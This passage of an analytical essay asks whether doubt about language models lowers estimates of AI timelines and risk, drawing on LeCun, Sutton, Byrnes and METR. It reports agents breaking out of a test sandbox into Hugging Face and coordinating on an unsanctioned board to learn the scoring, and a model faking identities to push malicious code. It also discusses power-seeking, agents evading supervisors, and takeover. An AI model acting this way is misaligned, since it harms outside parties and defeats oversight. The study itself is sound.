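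Some critics have no design for a successor to language models and no laboratory that depends on one. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep underestimating the problem, partly because they mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI will change society over decades because people and institutions adopt technology slowly. Neither work gives a year for human-level AI. Kersting told Barfield that it will take "a long time, if ever" for computers to match human intelligence.

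These four seem to expect human-level AI later than Chollet or Sutskever do, or decline to give a date. But declining to give a date doesn't mean expecting a late one. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly doubt that a threshold called AGI would matter much, so they have little reason to predict when it will be crossed. They have also written a book and a newsletter that are sceptical of AI claims, so their reputations are at stake even though they have no laboratory.

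Four people can't show much in any case. Suppose that having a design makes no difference and that half of all critics would give a near date. Four critics picked at random would then all fail to give one with a probability of

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent,

which would be mildly interesting if anyone had picked them at random. In fact they are well known because they are sceptics. And even a large, well-chosen group would leave the main question open, because selection and incentives both predict that critics without laboratories will give later dates. Telling the two apart takes forecasts from the same person before and after founding a company. Of the critics here, only Sutton has given probabilities for the same two years on both sides of that line.

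## Whether the critics' views on danger depend on their dates

LeCun and Sutton worry much less about AI than many of their colleagues do, mostly for reasons that don't depend on when human-level AI will arrive. LeCun thinks engineers can keep AI under control whenever it arrives, although part of his argument depends on having enough time. Sutton expects AI to take over from people eventually and thinks they should be open to it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is at least as sure as they are that language models will fall short, and he expects human-level AI at about the same time. Yet he thinks that whatever replaces language models will probably lead to catastrophe unless someone first solves a problem that is still open.

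### LeCun's argument

LeCun has made his case in pieces over several years, and most of it came up in his 2024 conversation with Fridman. It has five steps:

1. Human-level AI will not arrive as an event. Researchers will first build machines about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, and improve them from there.
2. Intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Evolution gave that drive to social species such as chimpanzees and people, but not to orangutans, which are clever and mostly solitary. A machine would have it only if somebody built it in.
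3. Designers can write guardrails into a machine's objectives.
4. Many developers will build AI systems, so the well-behaved ones can stop a rogue.
5. Safety will come from repeated testing and repair. Nobody "solved" the safety of jet engines in advance, and engineers made them reliable by improving them for decades.

The third step depends on LeCun's planning cycle, where a guardrail is an extra term in the cost. If T is the cost of leaving the task undone, G the cost of breaking the guardrail and λ its weight, the planner minimises

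F = Σ [T(sₜ) + λG(sₜ)]

over the predicted states sₜ. Suppose a kitchen robot has to clear a table quickly, and G is high in any state where it hits someone. With a large enough λ, the planner rejects every plan that it predicts will end in a collision, however much time the plan would save. Further learning can't weaken the guardrail if the designers fix G. This is a real advantage over a language model, whose developers can only train it to behave well and hope that the training covers the situation.

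But the guardrail works only if the world model predicts the collision and G measures what the designers care about. A cost for hitting people is fairly easy to write, but one for deceiving them is much harder, and a capable planner searches for any plan that scores well, including ones its designers never thought of. Byrnes argued in a response to LeCun's 2022 paper that this problem is unsolved. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, partly defends LeCun's design, but only with changes to the architecture that might address the problem.

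The second step has a well-known weakness. An agent that doesn't want power for its own sake can still seek it, because computers, money and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) gives the example of an AI that could probably do its task better by sending out a copy of itself to spread across the internet and gather resources. LeCun can answer that a guardrail would forbid such plans, but safety then depends entirely on the third step.

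### If human-level AI came in five years

The five steps depend on time to very different degrees:

| Step | If human-level AI came by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| Gradual arrival | Could still hold, but each stage would be short |
| No drive to dominate unless built in | Unaffected |
| Guardrails in the objectives | Holds only for a machine of LeCun's kind |
| Many systems check one another | Holds if no developer is far ahead |
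| Repeated testing and repair | Much weaker |

The entry for guardrails is more about how human-level AI is built than when it arrives. LeCun has long said that language models cannot be reliably controlled, and he considers this tolerable because he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. If a language model reached human level in 2031, it would no longer be weak, and by his own account it still couldn't be reliably controlled. His calm about the next few years therefore depends partly on his forecast that language models won't reach human level.

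Testing and repair need time more directly. Suppose engineers take a year to find and fix the worst faults in each generation of a system, and that each round halves the chance of a serious failure. Five rounds leave

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

of the original chance, while 20 rounds leave about one millionth. The halving is invented, but any steady rate of improvement gives a large difference. LeCun's argument is much stronger if human-level AI comes in the 2040s, as he probably expects, than if it comes in 2031.

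More time helps only if people survive the early failures and learn from them. After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage while other aircraft keep flying. If a failing AI could prevent anyone from repairing it, people might not get another chance to fix it. LeCun relies on the first machines being limited, since the faults of a machine with the intelligence of a cat would show while it was still easy to switch off.

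### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called this and other recent incidents "totally preventable", for reasons that don't involve a date for human-level AI. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained them. He also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

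Others also blame the company. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in, as Forlini notes. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

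That motive supports both sides. The agents showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone, as LeCun would predict, but they attacked an outside organization because it helped them reach an ordinary goal. If agents can do this while doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", LeCun has described the problem that worries his opponents. The incident is also weak evidence against his fourth step, since hundreds of agents worked together instead of restraining one another. However, they all belonged to one company, and he expects rival developers' systems to provide the checks.

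Both sides can agree that a better sandbox would have stopped the attack, but they disagree about what the failure implies. A preventable failure is still a bad sign if the people who failed to prevent it will also have to contain much stronger systems, and LeCun's low opinion of the labs' security adds to the concern. He could reply that engineers learn from incidents like this, as his fifth step describes. That is a good answer as long as later failures are as visible and as limited as this one.

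LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm. He said that some high-school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). This helps explain why he argues so fiercely, but it doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. Hinton and Bengio are both deeply concerned about the danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports that Bengio fears machines with "preservation goals" of their own could cause human extinction within 10 years.

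### Sutton on succession

Sutton's lack of alarm comes instead from his view that succession, either to AI or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons: no government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

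Sutton's argument contains no date, so a 20-year delay wouldn't change it. Its first claim is true but too weak to support his conclusion, because countries that disagree about nearly everything can still agree on a particular limit, as they have for some weapons. The fourth claim is the most doubtful. The most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful, although the much larger gap between people and chimpanzees fits the claim better. The claim is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't lead to domination. But Sutton's version doesn't require a drive to dominate. People might hand over one decision after another simply because the machines made better decisions.

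His values are separate from all this. He thinks people should be proud of bringing about what he considers one of the great transitions in the history of the universe. Until now, he says, people could make new intelligent beings only by having children, without understanding how their minds work, but soon they will be able to design them. In his view, people can choose whether to regard AIs as humanity's offspring or as strangers. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change, and he warns against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first".

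Patel accepted the four claims but remained uneasy about the conclusion. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, so calling AIs part of the family doesn't make it safe to hand them power. He also said a Russian tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer. When he suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on.

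Sutton did say that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and he called this condition very important. It doesn't fit well with his factual argument, which implies that succession will come whether people agree to it or not. But it means that he cares how succession happens. A violent takeover would fail his condition, and he allowed that some forms of succession would be bad. He also warned that a digital mind might absorb knowledge from another system, along with hidden goals that then take it over. He raised this as a danger to the AIs, but it would be just as dangerous for anyone who depended on them.

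Sutton thinks people are almost certain to lose control in the long run, but he wouldn't call a peaceful loss of control a catastrophe. His low concern therefore shouldn't count as a low estimate of how likely that loss is. Readers who would call it a catastrophe can treat his factual claims as evidence and set aside his values.

### Byrnes and the sudden arrival

Some critics of language models are worried about what comes next. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people can see what it does. Byrnes is far more pessimistic and doesn't expect a gradual release.

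Byrnes's argument begins much as LeCun's and Sutton's do. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he says that language models will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever". He thinks they get their abilities mostly by imitating human text, which naturally limits them to what people already know. He sees the human brain as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, and its design has to fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Brains that evolved on the savannah later invented science and rockets without any change of design. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which somebody will eventually discover.

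He expects this algorithm to need very little computing. His guess is a thousandth of what developers used in 2022 to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. One reader of the post put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000, so Byrnes's training run would cost about

$200,000 × (2 × 10²²)/(3 × 10²³) ≈ $13,000.

Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and governments couldn't find them by watching large data centres.

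"Foom" is slang for a very fast rise from unimpressive to superintelligent. Byrnes expects one because a brain-like system would start from nothing rather than by copying people, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. A language model becomes useful early because imitation easily gives it human skills. A brain-like system would be worse than a language model for most of its development, and hardly anyone would notice it. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled player, but little more to go far beyond it. By analogy, Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take between zero and two years, and at most about 30 person-years of research. If he is right, LeCun's first and fifth steps both fail, because nobody would have years of experience with weaker versions.

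*Foom & Doom 2* explains why Byrnes thinks such a system would also be harder to align, that is, to give goals its makers would approve of. When a language model writes something kind, it does so mostly because people write kind things in similar situations. A brain-like agent would instead get its goals from reinforcement learning. He imagines an agent that watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing gets you ice cream, and perhaps what Ahmed wants, but none of this gives it a reason to care about Ahmed. It would care only if its reward function made it care, and he says nobody knows how to write such a function. Punishing an agent whenever supervisors notice bad behaviour can teach it to avoid being caught.

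Continual learning adds to the difficulty. An agent that changes its own weights every day differs somewhat from the one that passed last month's safety test. A weaker AI also can't easily check its work. If an agent has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor that looks at one decision lacks everything the agent learned in that time. Sutton and Javed want continual learning for much the same reason that Byrnes fears it, which is that it would let a system go far beyond what anyone taught it.

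Byrnes expects the new kind of AI in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, which overlaps with the dates of LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever. He doesn't think the difference between 5 and 25 years matters much for decisions. Even if it takes 25 years, he writes, he is more likely to die because of superintelligence than from all other causes combined.

### Objections to Byrnes

Some of Byrnes's readers drew the opposite conclusion from his premise. One wrote that the success of language models is the only good reason to expect human-level AI soon, so their failure would be a relief, especially since neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another replied that computing on the scale of a human lifetime has only recently become cheap. He thought this might justify up to about a 25 percent chance of human-level AI within ten years, without counting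 language models. They disagree about when the danger would come, and Byrnes's argument still holds if it comes late.

Other readers doubted that intelligence has a simple core. Several different network designs perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that no single trick would make networks a thousand times more efficient, unless all these designs share the same flaw. One commenter noted that the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each needs one byte, the network would take up 100 terabytes, thousands of times what a gaming graphics card can hold. Nobody knows how many bytes a synapse needs, but if the estimate is even roughly right, far fewer groups could build such a system and governments would have a better chance of finding them, though the system would be no easier to align.

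A comment on *Foom and Doom 1* more directly disputes the expected lack of warning. Developers could combine the new method with a language model, or train it on a great deal of human data. The result would probably work better than the new method alone, so it would be useful early and people would see it improve. Developers seem quite likely to do this, since companies rarely abandon something that works, and LeCun's former colleagues have already connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model. Such a system would also bring back some of the human imitation that Byrnes considers the main reason today's models behave well.

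The progress of language models since 2025 is awkward for Byrnes's premise. He used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a hard problem can stay open for no obvious reason, and Alpöge and Claude have since proved it. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof probably contains more Lean code than people had ever written. On the same day, Alpöge and another mathematician announced a new result on the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A system limited to existing human knowledge seems unlikely to contribute this much. Byrnes could reply that a computer can check a proof but not a business plan, and his test for AGI is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help. He still held the premise in July 2026, when he published a post arguing that language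 models are "(still) mostly powered by imitative learning".

If Byrnes is wrong about that, he has more reason to worry about language models. He wrote in 2025 that if they came to get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning, people should become more concerned that the models would deceive them. Yudkowsky, who has long been more pessimistic than Byrnes, already regards the Riemann proof as a warning sign. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test, including the task "make AI better at making AI".

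The good behaviour of current models hasn't reassured Byrnes either. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* was prompted by how capable Anthropic's coding agent had become while remaining friendly, but it found that he still thought catastrophe likely. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, explains that he is worried about far better systems that would differ from today's models, so he doesn't count today's models as evidence either way. This position is consistent, but almost nothing people observe now could show it to be wrong. He thinks it would help to know how the human genome produces compassion, which he believes takes the equivalent of some dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what they are. He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky because programmers will be able to write an AI's drives directly, whereas human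 drives came from evolution.

### Similar machines, opposite conclusions

LeCun and Byrnes both expect agents that judge their plans by drives their designers gave them, but they disagree about how dangerous those agents will be. LeCun thinks designers can write the drives well enough and correct mistakes as they go. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write them, and that there will be little time for corrections. Sutton agrees with Byrnes that machines will end up with the power, but he minds much less. None of these disagreements is about whether language models will reach human level, so readers can infer almost nothing about how dangerous a researcher thinks AI will be from the researcher's view that language models are a dead end.

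Critics of language models also disagree about whether to welcome a successor. LeCun presents his architecture as a controllable alternative to language models. Byrnes thinks people trying to invent the next kind of AI are part of the problem, and he complains that nearly all of them describe their work in terms of safety.

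## How far doubt about language models lowers an estimate of risk

Even if language models never reach human-level AI, the danger from AI is remote only if no other route will succeed soon, or if the route that does is safe. People who quote LeCun or Sutton sometimes conclude that the danger is remote without establishing either condition. LeCun could defend the claim about safety, because he thinks his own design is controllable. Sutton's views support neither condition, because he gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040 and expects machines to end up with the power.

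### Adding the second route

Let L be the chance that language models reach human level by some date, and S the chance that a successor design does, meaning whatever a critic would build in their place. Human-level AI fails to arrive only if both routes fail. If the two are independent, the total chance is

1 − (1 − L)(1 − S).

Take the end of 2035. Sutton's July 2026 figures give an S of 33 percent, or 32.9 before rounding. An L of 50 percent is only an illustration. Together they give

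1 − 0.50 × 0.671 ≈ 0.66.

A reader who fully agrees with the critic sets L to zero, which halves the chance of human-level AI by 2035 to 33 percent. A reader who thinks the critic is as likely to be wrong as right should use an L of 25 percent, which gives a total of about 50 percent.

Sutton's forecast suits this sum because language models contribute very little to the forecast, so hardly anything is counted twice. But the forecast does include LeCun's work, so JEPA should not be added as a third route.

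The weak point is that S borrows a forecast about understanding intelligence. If a working machine comes three years after the understanding, S falls to 20 percent. Someone who thinks Sutton is simply too optimistic will want a much lower figure:

| S by 2035 | Total if L is 50% | If the critic has an even chance of being right | If the critic is certainly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
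| 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 5% | 53% | 29% | 5% |
| 1% | 51% | 26% | 1% |

The sceptical argument holds in the last row. A person who is sure that language models will fail, and who also thinks nobody will find a replacement by 2035, can reasonably call human-level AI remote. But this conclusion requires a lot of confidence. If the same person is only 90 percent sure that language models will fail, L is 5 percent and the total is 6 percent, nearly all of it from the chance that the critic is wrong about language models.

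The argument is also much stronger for near dates than for distant ones. For the end of 2030, Sutton's S is 10 percent and LeCun's is almost zero, so agreeing with them about language models removes most of the chance. But for 2040, Sutton's S is 50 percent.

### The chance of harm on each route

A chance of human-level AI is not yet a chance of harm. Let a be the probability that human-level AI built from language models causes a catastrophe, and b the same for a successor design. If each kind of machine brings its own danger, the total risk is

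1 − (1 − La)(1 − Sb).

With L at 50 percent, S at 33 percent and a at 10 percent, the effect of doubting language models depends almost entirely on b:

| Successor design | b | Risk if L is 50% | Risk if L is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable, as LeCun expects | 2% | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| As dangerous as a language model | 10% | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Much more dangerous, as Byrnes expects | 50% | 21% | 16% |

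The values of a and b are invented, and neither LeCun nor Byrnes has endorsed them. But they show that two people who fully agree that language models are a dead end can lower their estimates of risk by very different amounts, one by nearly nine tenths and the other by about a fifth.

Doubt about language models can even raise the estimate of risk. Suppose that if language models reached human level first, they would help people build the successor safely, so that it added no danger. In Byrnes's row the risk is then 0.50 × 10 percent plus 0.50 × 16 percent, or about 13 percent. If L is zero, the risk rises to 16 percent, because language models never reach human level and so can't help make the successor safe. This assumption is extreme, and Byrnes would probably not accept it, but a milder version is plausible.

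### When language models fall short

The formula can also be written as L + (1 − L)S. This form doesn't assume independence if S is the chance of a successor given that language models fall short, so S depends on why they fall short.

If they do so because computers stop improving, progress on Sutton's agent will slow too. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, predicted in December 2025 that AI progress would stall by 2027. One generation of chips tripled performance for 1.7 times the power. The next gave only 2.5 times the performance for another 1.7 times the power, and needed twice the chip area. Performance per watt therefore rose about 1.8 times and then 1.5 times. A disappointment could also lead investors to give up on AI in general. In either case S would be lower than Sutton's figure,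 which is the best argument for the sceptical conclusion.

Language models could become very useful to AI researchers and still fall short of human level. In that case, they could speed up the search for a method to replace them.

### What METR found in November 2026

METR, the organization that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures AI by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. If it continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in

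3.6 × log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 22 months,

or around September 2028.

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move the date above by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem, that multiplying the horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are nearly the same difficulty for a model, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range Fithian found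 the relationship close to linear, but this doesn't show whether it stays so for tasks that take months.

Models are weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. Finding a successor to language models is probably more like designing a test than fixing a program, because somebody has to decide which of many vague ideas deserves a year of work.

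Figures from inside the companies are lower as well. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, working without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs a finished model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the companies' figures with extrapolations from METR's chart for the length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In that comparison, the extrapolation for September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

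The 12-minute and 46 percent figures can both be right. Success seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer and to vary a lot with the kind of task, so agents can fail a fifth of the short tasks and still finish nearly half of the long ones. Naam is right that nobody could leave such a system alone for a month. But a researcher who can check results with little effort doesn't need 80 percent reliability, since failed attempts use up only computing time.

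### How much faster the search could go

METR had already published a more direct estimate on November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. The estimate covers only performance on well-specified tasks, an important limit which that description leaves out.

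Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Including models from all developers lowers the measured acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

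Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Suppose, generously, that the same factor applied to the search for a successor from 2031 on. Sutton's figures leave a 90 percent chance of still waiting at the end of 2030, and the next five years multiply it by 0.745. With the speed-up,

S = 1 − 0.90 × 0.745^1.7 ≈ 0.45,

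so the chance by 2035 would be 45 percent instead of 33.

The real effect is probably smaller. Robot experiments take physical time, and people still have to choose the ideas. If AI makes only half of the work 1.7 times as fast, the whole search goes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.7) ≈ 1.26 times as fast, and S is 38 percent. Even if that half took no time, the search would go only twice as fast, and S would be 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason for caution, since it reports acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. A new learning algorithm can be checked this way only partly, because a computer can run the experiment, but nobody knows beforehand which small experiment predicts success at full size.

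A small laboratory could benefit even if the large companies never look for a successor, because it can rent the same agents. This can be expensive: Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, which would be about $8.4 million a year if they did so every day. With the $1.03 billion it has raised, AMI Labs could pay that much for each of a dozen researchers for several years. Keen Technologies could have paid it for one researcher for a little over two years with the $20 million it had when Sutton joined.

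### Whether the critics' dates allow for this

Sutton's and LeCun's estimates probably don't allow for much help from AI with research. Sutton gave his latest figures in July 2026 and LeCun gave his latest lower limit in April, before METR published either report. Sutton's median also dates from about 2015, when hardly anyone expected language models to help with research. Neither he nor LeCun seems to have said how much help from AI he assumes.

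People who study the subject full-time also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, a new model was already at about 12 hours. Critics who think language models are a dead end probably didn't expect more help from them than these forecasters did.

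Lifland and colleagues, whose AI Futures Project wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have brought their dates forward by much more. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. In August, even the most bullish of them did not give this a 50% chance until near the end of 2028. If they are right, machines will soon be doing the whole search for a successor, and Sutton's date of 2040 is far too late whichever design succeeds.

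I would not put that much weight on one report. Their own model had given an acceleration this large less than a 4 percent chance, which suggests that the model was wrong in some way they have not yet worked out. According to Voss, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 as recently as January. A critic would also deny that a language model can become such a researcher, since that requires the kind of judgement METR found weak. But even a much smaller speed-up would make the critics' dates somewhat too late.

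The two routes may also merge. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that learning from human text is a useful start for learning from experience, much as fossil fuels were a step towards solar panels. He suggests letting a model decide when to train itself on something new, and rewarding it when that training helps it solve problems too long for its context. Sutton might call the result a successor to language models, and an AI company would probably call it the next version of its language model, but the name doesn't change the total chance. Even if language models reach human level first, Patel thinks the systems they go on to build will "almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

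### Whether language models hold the other routes back

Chollet has claimed the opposite, that the focus on language models set AGI back by five to ten years. His claim has some merit, because researchers who tune language models aren't working on program synthesis or continual learning, and a student who wants a job has good reason to study what the companies use.

But the same boom has made money available for alternatives. Without language models, investors probably would not have believed AI was valuable enough to give AMI Labs a billion dollars before it had a product. If the distraction slows the search for a successor to 70 percent of its natural speed, but AI assistance makes it 1.7 times as fast, the search goes about 1.2 times as fast overall, which raises S for 2035 from 33 to 37 percent. Nobody has measured the 70 percent, and a figure below about 60 percent would cancel the benefit.

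Chollet's claim is also poor support for the view that the danger is remote. If language models are holding the field back, researchers and money would move to the other routes once language models visibly failed, and S would rise as L fell. The danger would stay remote only if the money left AI altogether.

### What a delay is worth

Doubt about language models should shift some of the estimated risk to later years, even where it doesn't remove that risk. A delay gives researchers time to find out how to control these systems and governments time to write and test rules. The delay helps less if a new method makes much of the earlier safety work useless.

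Suppose that human-level AI built from language models in 2032, after ten years of safety work, would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that every ten further years of useful work would halve it. Now suppose instead that language models fall short, developers switch to a successor in 2037, and it reaches human level in 2042. Researchers will have spent 15 years studying language models and 5 studying the successor. If a share c of the earlier work carries over, the chance of catastrophe is

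20% × 0.5^((15c + 5 − 10)/10).

| Share of earlier work that carries over | Chance of catastrophe in 2042 |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One third | 20% |
| Half | 17% |
| All | 10% |

In this example, ten more years make people safer only if more than a third of the earlier work carries over to the new design. That threshold depends on the invented numbers, especially how long researchers have with the new design before it becomes powerful. Byrnes expects them to have very little time, while LeCun expects plenty.

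Secure sandboxes, rules for reporting incidents and liability laws should carry over well, because they don't depend on how a network learns. So should the kind of inspection METR carried out at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. But inspectors need a company's permission, and a new laboratory might not give it.

Other safety work depends on the system's design. Developers can now read much of what a reasoning model writes before it answers, and this text is often informative, though it isn't always an accurate record of the model's reasoning. A JEPA planner compares lists of numbers, so there would be no text to read. For the reasons Byrnes gives, safety training by imitation and one-off safety tests would also be less useful for an agent that keeps learning from its own experience. However, unlike a language model, LeCun's design has an explicit cost function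 that engineers can inspect.

Researchers can reduce the loss by studying the proposed successors to language models before they work. LeCun and Sutton have published enough detail to make this possible, and studying their designs would be useful even if only one succeeds. AI may also speed up safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the automated AI researcher the company hopes to build by March 2028 could work on safety too, but this would help only if the company assigns it enough safety work.

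### Distrusting a forecast and then using it

A sceptic can object that it is inconsistent to dismiss a critic's date as salesmanship and then cite it as evidence of danger. If founders exaggerate how soon their designs will work, Sutton's 33 percent is too high, and so is the total calculated from it.

The objection is valid for anyone who does both in the same estimate. A reader who distrusts Sutton's figure should use a lower S throughout. For example, someone who gives the figure an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise use 5 percent, gets an S of 19 percent.

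If someone argues that the danger is remote because Sutton says language models are a dead end, it is still fair to reply that Sutton also gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The reply doesn't assume that his date is correct, only that the person can't rely on his authority for the conclusion and needs a separate reason to reject the date.

A founder's incentives also affect both of the critic's claims. Someone raising money for a replacement may exaggerate how soon it will work, and may also exaggerate how badly language models will do. A reader who corrects for salesmanship should therefore lower S and raise L. Taking both claims at face value gives 33 percent for 2035. If the correction lowers S to 20 percent and raises L from zero to 25, the total is

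1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 40 percent,

which is higher than before. The correction may not be needed, though, since the evidence that incentives shaped these dates is weak. It is also reasonable to trust a critic more on one claim than on the other, as with LeCun on JEPA and on language models.

### Harm without human-level AI

All these calculations leave out the risk from language models that fall short of human level but can still deceive people or break into computers. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, but the attack on Hugging Face did reach an outside company.

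These dangers are so far much smaller than the ones Byrnes or Bengio describes. METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But fraud, break-ins and badly supervised agents already cause people problems, and would still do so even if every critic were right about human-level AI.
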